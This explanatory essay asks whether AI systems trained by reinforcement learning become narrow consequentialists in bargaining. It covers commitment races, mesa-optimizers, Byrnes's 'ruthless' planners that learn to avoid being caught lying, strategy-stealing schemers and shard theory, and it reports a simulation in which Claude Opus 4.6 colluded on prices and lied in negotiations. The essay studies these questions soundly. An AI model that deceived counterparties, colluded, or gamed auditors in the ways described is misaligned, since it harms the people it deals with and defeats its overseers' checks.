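# What bargaining and commitment habits AI systems learn in training, and whether they become consequentialists

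## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

People have habits in how they respond to offers, promises and threats when they bargain. Some keep their word even when it is to their disadvantage, some give in to whoever makes the most convincing threat, and some consider only what they can still gain. AI systems that negotiate, trade or share resources also respond in characteristic ways. They learn these habits in training rather than from explicit programming. The question is which bargaining habits training produces, and especially whether a capable system becomes a consequentialist, an agent that chooses its actions only by their future results.

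### What training is and what it leaves behind

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whatever produces it inside the system. Examples include refusing low offers and giving in to credible threats. A system can have a disposition without having feelings or intentions. A thermostat, for example, has a disposition to switch on the heating when the room cools.

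A *policy* is the whole rule, learned or written, that determines what an agent does given what it observes. It can be one line of code, such as "accept any offer above zero", or a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths. Dispositions are patterns in a policy. Anyone can see them by reading the one-line program, but finding them in a neural network mostly requires putting the system in the relevant situation and watching what it does.

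Many of the systems in dispute are large language models, which generate text and increasingly use it to act. Developers "grow" these models rather than program them, as *Persona selection model*, an explainer from Claude's developer Anthropic, puts it. This training happens in stages.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model goes through an immense quantity of text, mostly by human authors, and the training procedure adjusts its connections to make it better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Good prediction requires much more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a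 job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation the model wrote, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. So a pretrained model has already learned to portray many promises, betrayals and deals before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way.

The later stages, called *post-training*, shape the model's conduct. Developers may train the model further on examples chosen for this purpose. They also use *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized actions less likely. The reward can come from human judgements of the model's answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the mathematics is correct. Developers now use reinforcement learning on all major general-purpose models to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far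 faster than our annual report can track*. The method doesn't require a language model. Researchers also apply it to small agents that start with no human text and learn only by playing games with one another.

The data, the tasks, the rewards and the other agents that a system meets in training together make up its *training environment*.

### The narrow consequentialist

The relevant sense of "consequentialist" comes from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a forum post about conflict between advanced AI systems. The post uses the word for agents that choose "entirely on the basis of the expected consequences" of their actions. Such agents do not care about historical facts, such as whether their current options exist because somebody behaved maliciously. Philosophers also use "consequentialism" for a family of moral theories, so *narrow consequentialist* is a safer label.

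In symbols, a narrow consequentialist picks the action *a* that makes the following sum as large as possible, taken over all the outcomes *o* that might follow:

Σ P(*o* | *a*, *h*) × U(*o*)

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, P is the agent's estimate of an outcome's probability, and U is the value it places on that outcome. P depends on *h*, because someone who has cheated before may well cheat again, but U does not.

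The definition needs that last restriction because without it every agent would count as a consequentialist. For example, we could say that an agent that always obeys the moral law values the outcome "I obeyed the moral law" and picks whatever action brings it about. We could describe any agent as maximising value in this way by assigning 1 to "the agent followed its policy" and 0 to everything else. Kokotajlo explicitly set aside this trivial sense of consequentialism.

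Two cases show how the restriction excludes a promise-keeper. An agent has ten coins and can keep them or give them to a neighbour. In one case it promised yesterday to give them away, and in the other it promised nothing. The neighbour has forgotten the promise and nobody else heard it, so the agent can bring about the same futures in both cases. A narrow consequentialist must therefore do the same thing in both. A promise-keeper hands over the coins only if it promised to, so it is not a narrow consequentialist. The post describes the definition as "somewhat fuzzy", and an agent that valued fair outcomes for their own sake would be hard to classify.

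Marks and colleagues use "consequentialist" more loosely, as roughly a synonym for agency, by which they mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. A lawyer who plans a case months ahead and never breaks a promise has agency in this sense but does not meet the narrow definition. Evidence that a model plans is therefore not by itself evidence that it is a consequentialist in the narrow sense.

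*The Commitment Races problem* describes narrow consequentialists as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves because they adapt to whatever incentives other agents have set up, however those incentives arose. Reputation moderates this behavior, since even a narrow consequentialist will resist a bully if giving in today would invite more bullying later. The behavior becomes a problem when the stakes are very high or reputation matters little.

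### Ten units to divide

The ultimatum game is one of the simplest settings in which all this matters. A proposer suggests how to split 10 units between itself and a responder, in whole units. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if it refuses, both get nothing. They play once and never meet again.

Suppose the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9. A narrow consequentialist responder accepts, because 1 is more than the 0 it would get by rejecting. Accepting is its *best response*, the action with the highest payoff for it, given what the other side has done. A proposer that foresees this has no reason to offer more.

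If the responder instead refuses any offer under 4, and the proposer knows this, a proposer that cares only about its own payoff will offer exactly 4, because keeping 6 is better than keeping nothing. The responder gets 3 more units than it would from an offer of 1, without ever having to refuse. Yet if an offer of 1 did arrive, the responder would lose a unit by refusing it and gain nothing. The responder therefore benefits from having a disposition that a narrow consequentialist, considering only what happens after the offer, would not act on.

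The same disposition fails against a proposer that has already bound itself to a 9–1 split. The responder refuses the offer of 1, and both get nothing. The four combinations have the following outcomes, with the proposer's share first.

| | Responder accepts anything above 0 | Responder refuses anything under 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer knows the responder's rule and can still choose | 9–1 | 6–4 |
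| Proposer has already bound itself to 9–1 | 9–1 | 0–0 |

Which responder does better depends on the proposers it meets. If a share *q* of proposers have bound themselves, the stubborn responder earns 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, while the accepting one always earns 1. The stubborn responder therefore does better as long as *q* is below three quarters. We can't say which disposition is "rational" without knowing *q*, and a training environment where few proposers have bound themselves would reward different behavior from one where most have.

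The outcome also depends on which side learns of the other's commitment before making its own. If the responder has not yet settled on a rule when it learns that the proposer has committed to 9–1, it does best to take the 1 unit. A proposer that learns of the responder's rule before committing does best to offer 4. Each side would therefore like to commit before it finds out what the other has done.

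### Commitment and the game of Chicken

An agent makes a *commitment* when it binds its own later choice so that others will take that into account. The standard illustration is Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 100. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A driver does best to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight, since losing 1 is better than losing 100.

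So a driver can win by pulling off her steering wheel and throwing it out of the window in full view of the other driver. She can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best response is to swerve. If the other driver is blindfolded, throwing the wheel away doesn't influence their choice and only makes her more likely to die.

If both drivers are narrow consequentialists, each wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. *The Commitment Races problem* takes its title from this situation. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. "Before" refers to what each agent knows about the others when it chooses, not necessarily to clock time. The danger is that two agents commit without knowing what the other has committed to, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

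In the post's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Both are reasonable standards of fairness, but they do not always pick the same division. When the two systems meet years later, they end up in an all-out war that neither would have chosen.

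People are partly safe from this because they are bad at binding themselves. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately for her parents, she could not commit herself to carrying out the threat. Software that can alter its own code might be able to make that kind of commitment.

### How the question arose

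A commenter on the post objected that only agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent get drawn into such races. Suppose a fair split is 5–5 and the other side demands 6. The commenter proposed accepting with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, the amount it would have received by asking for its fair share, so committing earlier does not help it.

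The post's author largely agreed, and added that this responder is not a consequentialist in the narrow sense. After a demand for 6, accepting gives the responder 4 and refusing gives it nothing, yet it refuses about one time in six. An agent that deserved to be called rational would probably do something similar, but it remained an open question whether the AI systems people actually build would. The author observed that an expert asked to explain rationality will probably describe a standard decision theory or the game theorist's advice to play a best response, both of which are consequentialist in the narrow sense. An AI might come to reason this way too, because it was designed to, because it learned to early on, or because training rewarded it.

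It might instead learn other ways of behaving from its environment. Human societies have developed oaths, shame and ideas of a fair share over a long time, and a system that learned from their history could acquire defences against exploitation without working them out from first principles. The post's author came to expect that realistic agents would start out with such defences unless somebody built them otherwise, and even suspected that agents who understand commitment races would move away from narrow consequentialism. Another participant was much less hopeful, since people often give in to threats and there seemed little reason to expect a machine that learns from them to do better.

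The argument has since extended to existing AI systems. *On the Adolescence of Technology* discusses a passage in which Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, disputes the assumption that AI models pursue a single goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He says that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining.

### Three questions that often run together

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once one separates three things that people ask at the same time.

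Which dispositions does training produce in the situations it covers? For example, if a system plays thousands of ultimatum games against stubborn opponents, does it learn to offer 4, and does it learn to refuse an offer of 1?

Another question is how far those dispositions carry over to situations unlike those the system was trained on. Researchers call this *generalisation*. A system that refuses unfair splits of 10 units might or might not refuse an unfair clause in a contract, or an unfair split when the stakes are a million times larger.

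When the system acts, it may choose by predicting the consequences of each option and taking the one with the best results. It may instead act from habits that are triggered by familiar situations, without estimating results at all.

Behaviour alone often doesn't settle this last question. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A search over consequences would explain this, if the model predicted that collusion and lies would raise profits and considered nothing else. But human writing contains many cartels and bluffing merchants, and a model with a habit of acting like a ruthless trader when running a business would have done the same. To tell the two explanations apart, one could change the simulation so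 that collusion visibly loses money. A system that searches over consequences should then stop colluding, whereas one that runs on habit might continue for a while.

Even that test may assume too clean a division. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo (ricraz) argues for a gradual spectrum from "heuristic" to "agent", on which simple rules of thumb can combine into something that pursues consequentialist goals. He is commenting on shard theory, which proposes that training builds up many small drives ("shards"). Its proponents estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

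There are three competing answers to these questions. The first is that learners become consequentialists as they grow more capable. Its advocates in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argue that open-ended intellectual progress either needs "ruthless consequentialist agency" or creates it. The second is that learners keep a collection of habits, each tied to the kind of situation in which training rewarded it. The third is that systems trained on human writing adopt human character and norms, so a model bargains much like the sort of person it has learned to portray.

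## The case that capable learners become consequentialists

When people worry about consequentialist AI, they usually have in mind a way of choosing that has four steps. The system

1. generates several plans,
2. predicts what would follow from each,
3. evaluates those results, and
4. carries out the plan whose expected results score highest.

A system that buys computer chips for a factory might consider opening with a low bid, telling the truth about its deadline, inventing a rival supplier, or threatening to cancel an older order. It estimates the price each option would lead to and chooses the one that scores best. In practice, proposing, predicting and evaluating overlap, because a good planner uses its predictions to decide which plans to develop. The formula for a narrow consequentialist takes its probabilities from the predictions and its values from the evaluation. If the evaluation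 covers only future results, the system is a narrow consequentialist.

Generating plans and predicting their results are separate abilities, and they carry different dangers. A chess computer that moves its pieces with a robot arm will beat its human opponent more often if it gets better at predicting results. If it gets better at generating plans, it may think of threatening the opponent with the arm until he resigns.

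### Why training on results favours this pattern

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, however the system arrived at them. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game is splitting 10 units and meets two kinds of responder equally often. One kind accepts any offer above 0, the other refuses anything under 4, and the proposer can tell which it faces. If it always offers 4, it keeps 6. If it always offers 1, it keeps 9 from the first kind and nothing from the second, an average of 4.5. A proposer that predicts the response to each possible offer and picks the best one keeps 9 from the first kind and 6 from the second, an average of 7.5. Training on payoffs will therefore push the system away from both fixed habits.

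Training won't necessarily push the system towards prediction, though. A pair of habits, "offer 1 to the accepting kind" and "offer 4 to the stubborn kind", also earns 7.5, so with only two kinds of responder, rewards don't favour the planner. The case for planning applies when there are too many kinds of situation for training to supply a habit for each.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) presented the original version of this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, regardless of how its behaviour looks from outside, and Evan Hubinger called it very "mechanistic" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A bottle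 cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

Training is a search through a neural network's possible settings for ones that do well on the training objective. It may sometimes find a network that also searches, but through possible actions. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and point out that its objective can differ from the one it was trained on. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may end up searching for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Similarly, a negotiator trained only on deals where signing was profitable might end up seeking signatures rather than profit.

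Their main argument concerns variety. Training can do only a limited amount of selection. Measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies, and call the total *T*. Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spread its selection over habits for all *N* of them. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on finding a network that searches, which then contributes *x* bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

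(*T* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits of selection. Take some invented numbers: *T* is 1,000, and a network that contributes 10 bits costs 500 to find. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone get 100 bits each, while the searching network gets 50 + 10 = 60, so habits win. With 1,000 kinds, habits get 1 bit each and the searching network gets 10.5. The balance tips at 50 kinds of situation.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For bargaining, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. A single rule such as "refuse less than 40 percent" covers an enormous number of negotiations, and human customs include many rules like it. If a few such rules do well almost everywhere, *N* is much smaller than the number of different deals, and a network that searches has less of an advantage in training.

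Their other argument is that a general method can be more compact than a specific solution. Directions through one large maze take a lot of space to write down, while a method for finding a path through any maze is short. Training procedures tend to find simple solutions, so training might produce the general method even if the system only ever sees one maze. Having people in the environment may also push a system toward planning. People often plan, so a system that predicts them well probably has to represent planning, and it could use the same machinery to make its own plans. This applies to negotiation more than to most tasks, because the other side is also planning.

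Some pressures work against search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. If training penalises slow answers, it favours ready-made habits over search at the moment of choice. Training also improves networks in small steps, so it may never produce a full search procedure if a partial one is no use. But search is easier for a system that can store intermediate results. Language models can do this by writing out their reasoning before they answer, so the pressure towards search is probably stronger now than in 2019.

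Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory and expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They were unsure whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective. They gave a reason to expect training in varied environments to produce planners, but left open what those planners would aim at.

### Byrnes's argument from impressive feats

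Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of future AI, made a broader argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He starts from what a superintelligence could do, such as found an innovative company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm. An AI that picked its actions at random would have essentially no chance of doing either, so something must explain how a superintelligence finds the right actions.

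Byrnes claims that only two explanations of how an AI can act capably work in practice. The first, which he calls consequentialism, is that the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning, in which a system tries out plans on an internal model of the world, both work this way. The second is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and the system then does it.

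Imitation and the pursuit of a goal may not be the only two options. When readers pressed him, Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also produce impressive feats, but he doubted that it leads to superintelligence. If another approach plausibly did, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is reasonable as a view of the field today, but it can't rule out a method nobody has found yet. One reader pointed out that people also learn a great deal by being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes replied that surprise corrects our beliefs about how things are but doesn't settle what we should do. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a system must choose its actions by imitation or by pursuing a goal.

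The next step in the argument is that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Byrnes points out that humans have roughly the same brains they had in Pleistocene Africa, and have since invented language, science and a 100-trillion-dollar economy without anyone giving them the training data. He thinks they did this through reinforcement learning and planning in their brains. Some readers rejected this step, arguing that a perfect imitator of humans would invent things as humans do. They and Byrnes disagree about whether imitation can reproduce open-ended learning.

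Byrnes concludes from this that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and developers will eventually get there with another kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. If someone does find a way to get language models to superintelligence, he argues, it will be by making them draw on the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first outcome, but thinks the resulting system will be ruthless by default in either case.

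The dilemma lets Byrnes accept that today's language models are mostly not ruthless. He argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that imitation largely determines their competent behaviour, and most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless either. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised that Anthropic's coding assistant was so capable and still friendly, and they discussed post-training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. So a friendly chatbot is evidence neither for nor against his view.

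Developers use more and more reinforcement learning, and one reader asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models stayed non-psychopathic even when it dominated their training. Byrnes answered that it matters whether reinforcement learning has made the effects of pretraining irrelevant, not how much computing power it uses. He then named three results that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only on automatically checked rewards, and got something that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a non-psychopathic model emerged from so much reinforcement learning that nobody could recognise its written reasoning as any language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the pretrained model had almost no chance of producing, around 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, however cleverly one sampled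 from it. He added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, but these are still real commitments. The theory is far from a direct test, because developers don't normally train general-purpose models without any human text.

### How "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying"

Byrnes calls a system "ruthless" if it doesn't care about other people or norms except where they affect its own goals. He expects such systems because reinforcement learning and planning algorithms exist to find whatever actions score highest on an objective. He calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn harmless-sounding objectives into alarming ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes "maximise the probability that the human is happy", which a system could do by drugging the human by force.

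Suppose that inventing a rival bid in a negotiation gains the system 3 units, and that it loses 10 if an auditor exposes the lie. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the lie is worth 3 − 10*p* on average. A system that chooses actions by their expected results will favour lying whenever *p* is below 30 percent. The developers wanted to penalise lying, but the penalty falls only on lies that the auditor finds. More training with the same auditor may just make the system better at estimating *p*. An honest negotiator would refuse to invent the bid even if *p* were zero, but nothing in this setup rewards that refusal.

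Byrnes supports the claim with the experience of people who worked on reinforcement learning agents and planners in the 2010s, before language models became dominant. He says they will report that these algorithms are ruthless whenever they work at all, unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it. He also cites a 2020 DeepMind blog post on specification gaming, in which systems satisfy an objective as written but miss its purpose. This is good evidence that search finds the gaps in a badly written objective, but weaker evidence about a system that had already learned many human norms before reinforcement learning began.

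Humans are an obvious counterexample. Byrnes believes that human brains run on reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people would comfort a dying relative even if nobody would ever find out. He thinks this is because evolution gave humans social instincts, through an unusual reward function that makes us care about others directly. AI developers write the reward function themselves, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write one that works like ours. He therefore expects powerful AI to be ruthless by default, but he thinks there is probably a way to build it without ruthlessness, and he is looking for one.

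A critic in the comments thought ordinary selection might be enough to favour systems that simply follow the rules. If opportunities to cheat are rare and the punishment is severe, a system that keeps looking for chances to cheat may get less reward than one that doesn't. He said he would do badly himself if he only pretended to care about his friends, because people are good at reading each other. Byrnes replied that a clever schemer can notice when honesty works better and behave honestly too, an argument he calls strategy-stealing. Training would then be neutral between the schemer and the rule-follower at best, and would more likely favour the schemer.

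The strategy-stealing argument assumes that scheming has almost no downside. But a schemer has to check each situation for a chance to cheat, and it will sometimes be penalized because it wrongly judged that cheating was safe. An honest system never takes that risk. Byrnes answers that a superintelligence would make few such mistakes. The argument therefore gets stronger as the system gets more capable relative to its overseers, and it has little bearing on a system whose overseers can still catch it regularly.

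### Kokotajlo's three routes

Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons for worrying about narrow consequentialists are more modest and don't depend on superintelligence. He described three ways an advanced AI might become one, and claimed only a "nonzero chance" that this would happen.

Developers might build a consequentialist deliberately. A team that builds the textbook advice to play a best response into a negotiating system has made a narrow consequentialist, perhaps without having thought about threats.

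The system might also pick up the idea from its surroundings early on, before it is very clever, as people do. This route doesn't fit neatly into Byrnes's division, because the system gets its consequentialism by imitation. Human writing includes game theory textbooks as well as stories about people who keep their word even when doing so harms them greatly. A model could learn from the textbooks that a sensible bargainer ignores the past and takes the best deal still available, and then apply that as a rule.

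Or training might favor consequentialism because it works. Kokotajlo observed that narrow consequentialism works well for an agent on its own and in many environments with several agents. When a system proves a theorem or plans a delivery route, nobody threatens it and it has no promise to keep, so it loses nothing by looking only at future results. Some bargaining can reward this habit too. In anonymous one-off games, proposers can't know a responder's rule in advance, so a responder that refuses an offer just loses the amount offered, and training would teach it to accept whatever it is offered.

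This last route is dangerous because a system might become wise enough to give up pure best-response reasoning, and able to change itself accordingly, only after it is caught in a commitment race. Kokotajlo later doubted that realistic agents would start out this way, so his list is best read as a set of ways things could go wrong, each of which needs a different precaution.

### Deep Blue never tried to bribe a judge

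One reader of Byrnes's post brought up Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. It was built only to win at chess and gave no weight to human welfare, but it never tried to blackmail an opponent or bribe a judge, because its search covered only moves on the chessboard. The reader suggested that one could probably build a superhuman stock trader the same way, with planning that never extended beyond the market.

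Byrnes agreed that such systems are possible, and he is happy to have ruthless AIs that play chess or design chips. But he argued that people will eventually also build AIs that can run companies for years or open up new fields of science, because those AIs would be enormously valuable and an AI that can't think beyond a chessboard can't do those jobs. He added that the narrow systems won't protect anyone from the broad ones.

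This answer seems right for the AIs Byrnes has in mind. Deep Blue was safe because its programmers had limited its options to legal chess moves. The same protection would work for a bidding program that can only submit a number. It won't work for a negotiator that writes free text to people, because to negotiate well it has to understand the other side's fears, debts and rivals, which is also what it would need to know to blackmail them.

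However, the example counts against a cruder version of the argument, in which any single-minded system will try everything. A planner can only choose among the plans it comes up with. If a learned system comes up with plans mostly by recalling what has worked before, it may never consider whole categories of conduct, even though nobody has forbidden them.

### A planner that values honesty

A deeper objection, also from the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is that a planner maximises the score its own internal evaluation gives to plans, because it has no direct access to the world. That evaluation works on the concepts the system has learned. These could include honesty, loyalty or keeping a promise, and the evaluation could give them weight for their own sake.

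The agent with ten coins has made a promise that everybody else has forgotten. Suppose its evaluation gives one point for each coin it keeps and twelve for keeping its word. It runs through all four steps: it considers keeping the coins and giving them away, predicts both outcomes, scores them at 10 and 12, and hands the coins over. If it had promised nothing, it would have kept them. This agent plans as thoroughly as any other, but it isn't a narrow consequentialist, because its choice depends on whether it made a promise yesterday. The discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* uses the term "impure consequentialism" for agents whose preferences are not all about future outcomes.

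So even if Hubinger and colleagues are right that varied training produces systems that search, it doesn't follow that those systems ignore promises.

The person who raised this objection also saw why it doesn't remove Byrnes's worry. A planner that searches long enough will look for plans that get a high honesty score, and some of those plans won't be honest. If its concept of honesty doesn't cover such cases, it might mislead a buyer with statements that are each literally true, or arrange for another program to lie. This is the same problem as learning "it's bad to get caught lying", except that the deception now goes undetected under the system's own concept of honesty.

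The same commenter offered a reason for hope. A planner that exploits errors in its own model of the world will make plans that fail, so developers have to solve this problem anyway to build a capable system. The same techniques might also stop the planner from exploiting errors in its understanding of honesty.

That hope is only partly justified, because outcomes expose only one of the two kinds of error. If a planner wrongly believes that a bridge will hold, the bridge collapses and the planner learns something. If it wrongly classifies a misleading statement as honest, the deal goes through and the planner benefits, so the mistake goes uncorrected unless somebody notices it and the training responds. A capable planner could value honesty and remain honest under pressure, but competence alone won't make it do so. It would need training in which somebody regularly catches misleading statements,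 including the ones that worked.

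## The case that learners keep habits tied to particular situations

People who worry about planners assume that training leaves a system with something to maximise. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed a common version of this assumption, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that the system need not end up with reward as its goal. He also developed shard theory with Quintin Pope.

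### One episode of training

Suppose a system is learning to sell used machines by email, and a buyer opens with a very low offer.

1. The system reads the email. Some of its connections respond to the low figure, others to the buyer's remark that his old machine broke down yesterday.
2. The network computes a probability for each possible reply. Say it is equally likely to hold its price or to lower it.
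3. It happens to hold the price, and the buyer pays.
4. The training program turns the sale into a reward, which is just a number.
5. The program works out which connections made holding the price more likely, and strengthens them in proportion to the reward.

The last step is *credit assignment*. In the simplest methods it follows the rule

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where θ stands for the connection strengths, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward, and α sets how large a step to take. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely.

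Suppose a single connection of strength *w* matters only when the opening offer is low, and the probability of holding the price is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>). At *w* = 0 this is 50 percent. If α is 1 and the reward is 4, the rule raises *w* by 4 × 0.5 = 2, which raises the probability to 88 percent. A reward of 1 would raise it to 62 percent.

The rule that changes the system uses R, but the system never has to observe or predict R. The episode strengthens the system's tendency to hold the price after a low opening offer. If buyers later start walking away from stubborn sellers, this simple system will keep holding its price 88 percent of the time until more training changes *w*.

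The same process could occur in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell the joke.

### Why a rewarded system need not want reward

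Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The selling system would be one if it reliably preferred a recorded sale with no buyer to a real sale that nobody recorded.

He gives two reasons to doubt that training usually produces such agents. The first is that credit assignment works on existing computations. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot has mostly been processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but nothing has trained it to act on that knowledge.

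The other is a reply to the objection that training selects the systems with the most reward and must therefore produce systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward equally favours systems that pursue anything that always comes with it, like the colour of the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. A system rewarded for sales may therefore have sales as a goal, or just have many habits that lead to them.

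*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's claim, reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had restricted his argument to methods that strengthen actions directly, without using a model of the world to plan. He later conceded that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be among the computations that get strengthened.

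Even where Turner is right, he doesn't answer Byrnes's argument that planners become ruthless. A system that wants sales, and searches for any way to get them, could lie as readily as one that wants reward. To avoid Byrnes's conclusion, one has to claim that training doesn't leave a system with any single overriding goal.

### Shards

Pope and Turner claim that learners keep such habits, which they call *shards*. A shard is an influence on decisions that reinforcement has built up and that particular contexts activate. In the selling system, a low offer might activate a tendency to hold out, while a direct question about a defect activates a tendency to answer truthfully. If the buyer makes a low offer and also asks about the gearbox, both tendencies affect the reply. Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* suggests that some shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough that we can model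 them as negotiating with one another.

A fact about the past can trigger a shard. The agent with ten coins might keep its promise because remembering it activates a tendency to hand over the coins, without any prediction of what will follow. So a system made of shards can easily fail to be a narrow consequentialist. This can also be bad, because training that rewards giving in to threats would build a habit of giving in.

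The theory doesn't specify where one shard ends and another begins, and almost any inconsistent behaviour can look like a conflict between shards. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, ran a more precise test in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top right corner. They then moved the cheese and recorded what the network did in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

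Guessing "cheese" every time was correct in 71.4 percent of the mazes, while a prediction from three distances in the maze was correct in 82.4 percent. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This is odd for a planner looking for the shortest route, because cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away, but it makes sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers a tendency to go towards it.

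Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the cheese. Changing one of that layer's 32,768 values often sent the network to a different place. So the network has something like a goal, and whether it pursues that goal depends partly on its surroundings. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such a system, but weaker evidence about capable systems, because this network is small and its training never separated the cheese from the corner.

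### Storing answers and working them out

An agent can work out what to do when a situation arises, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, or it can use a mapping from situations to good answers that it learned from earlier solutions. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the first *direct* optimisation and the second *amortised* optimisation. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation but using it takes little, so that initial computation is spread over many uses.

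With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to its current problem, while an amortised optimiser would only get better at reproducing the kind of solution in its training data. According to the post, which links shard theory to amortised systems, these systems should therefore stay closer to their past behaviour.

Stored answers can still be very good. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. They trained a network on about 15 billion of these estimates. The network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the highest, without examining any sequence of replies. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.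 It can't be relying on memorised positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one it has never seen.

Search still helps, according to ratings from a tournament between programs. A 400-point rating gap means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (value network) | 1992 | 2470 |
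| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, beside the Stockfish version that taught it | 2299 | 2711 |

The trained network is very good at winning chess games, although most of the computation was done during training. But it still compares moves by their expected results, so doing computation in advance doesn't rule out consequentialism. A negotiator could likewise learn to estimate quickly the profit from each reply, and lie whenever lying had the highest estimate.

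Stored skill can also transfer beyond the situations it was trained on. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested an imitation-trained network on unfamiliar positions and on variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, which gives one side a mass of pawns. The network reliably followed the rules but adapted its strategy less fully than search algorithms do. Against people online, though, it played Chess960 nearly as well as ordinary chess, so how far stored skill transfers depends on how strong the opponent is.

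Real systems often combine both methods. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses learned estimates to decide which moves its search should examine. People also act largely on habit in familiar situations and plan when something new and important comes up. The post on direct and amortised optimisation predicts that advanced AI will be a similar mixture that relies mostly on stored computation. That leaves open when the planning part takes over and what it may draw on.

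### Would a research AI break into a server?

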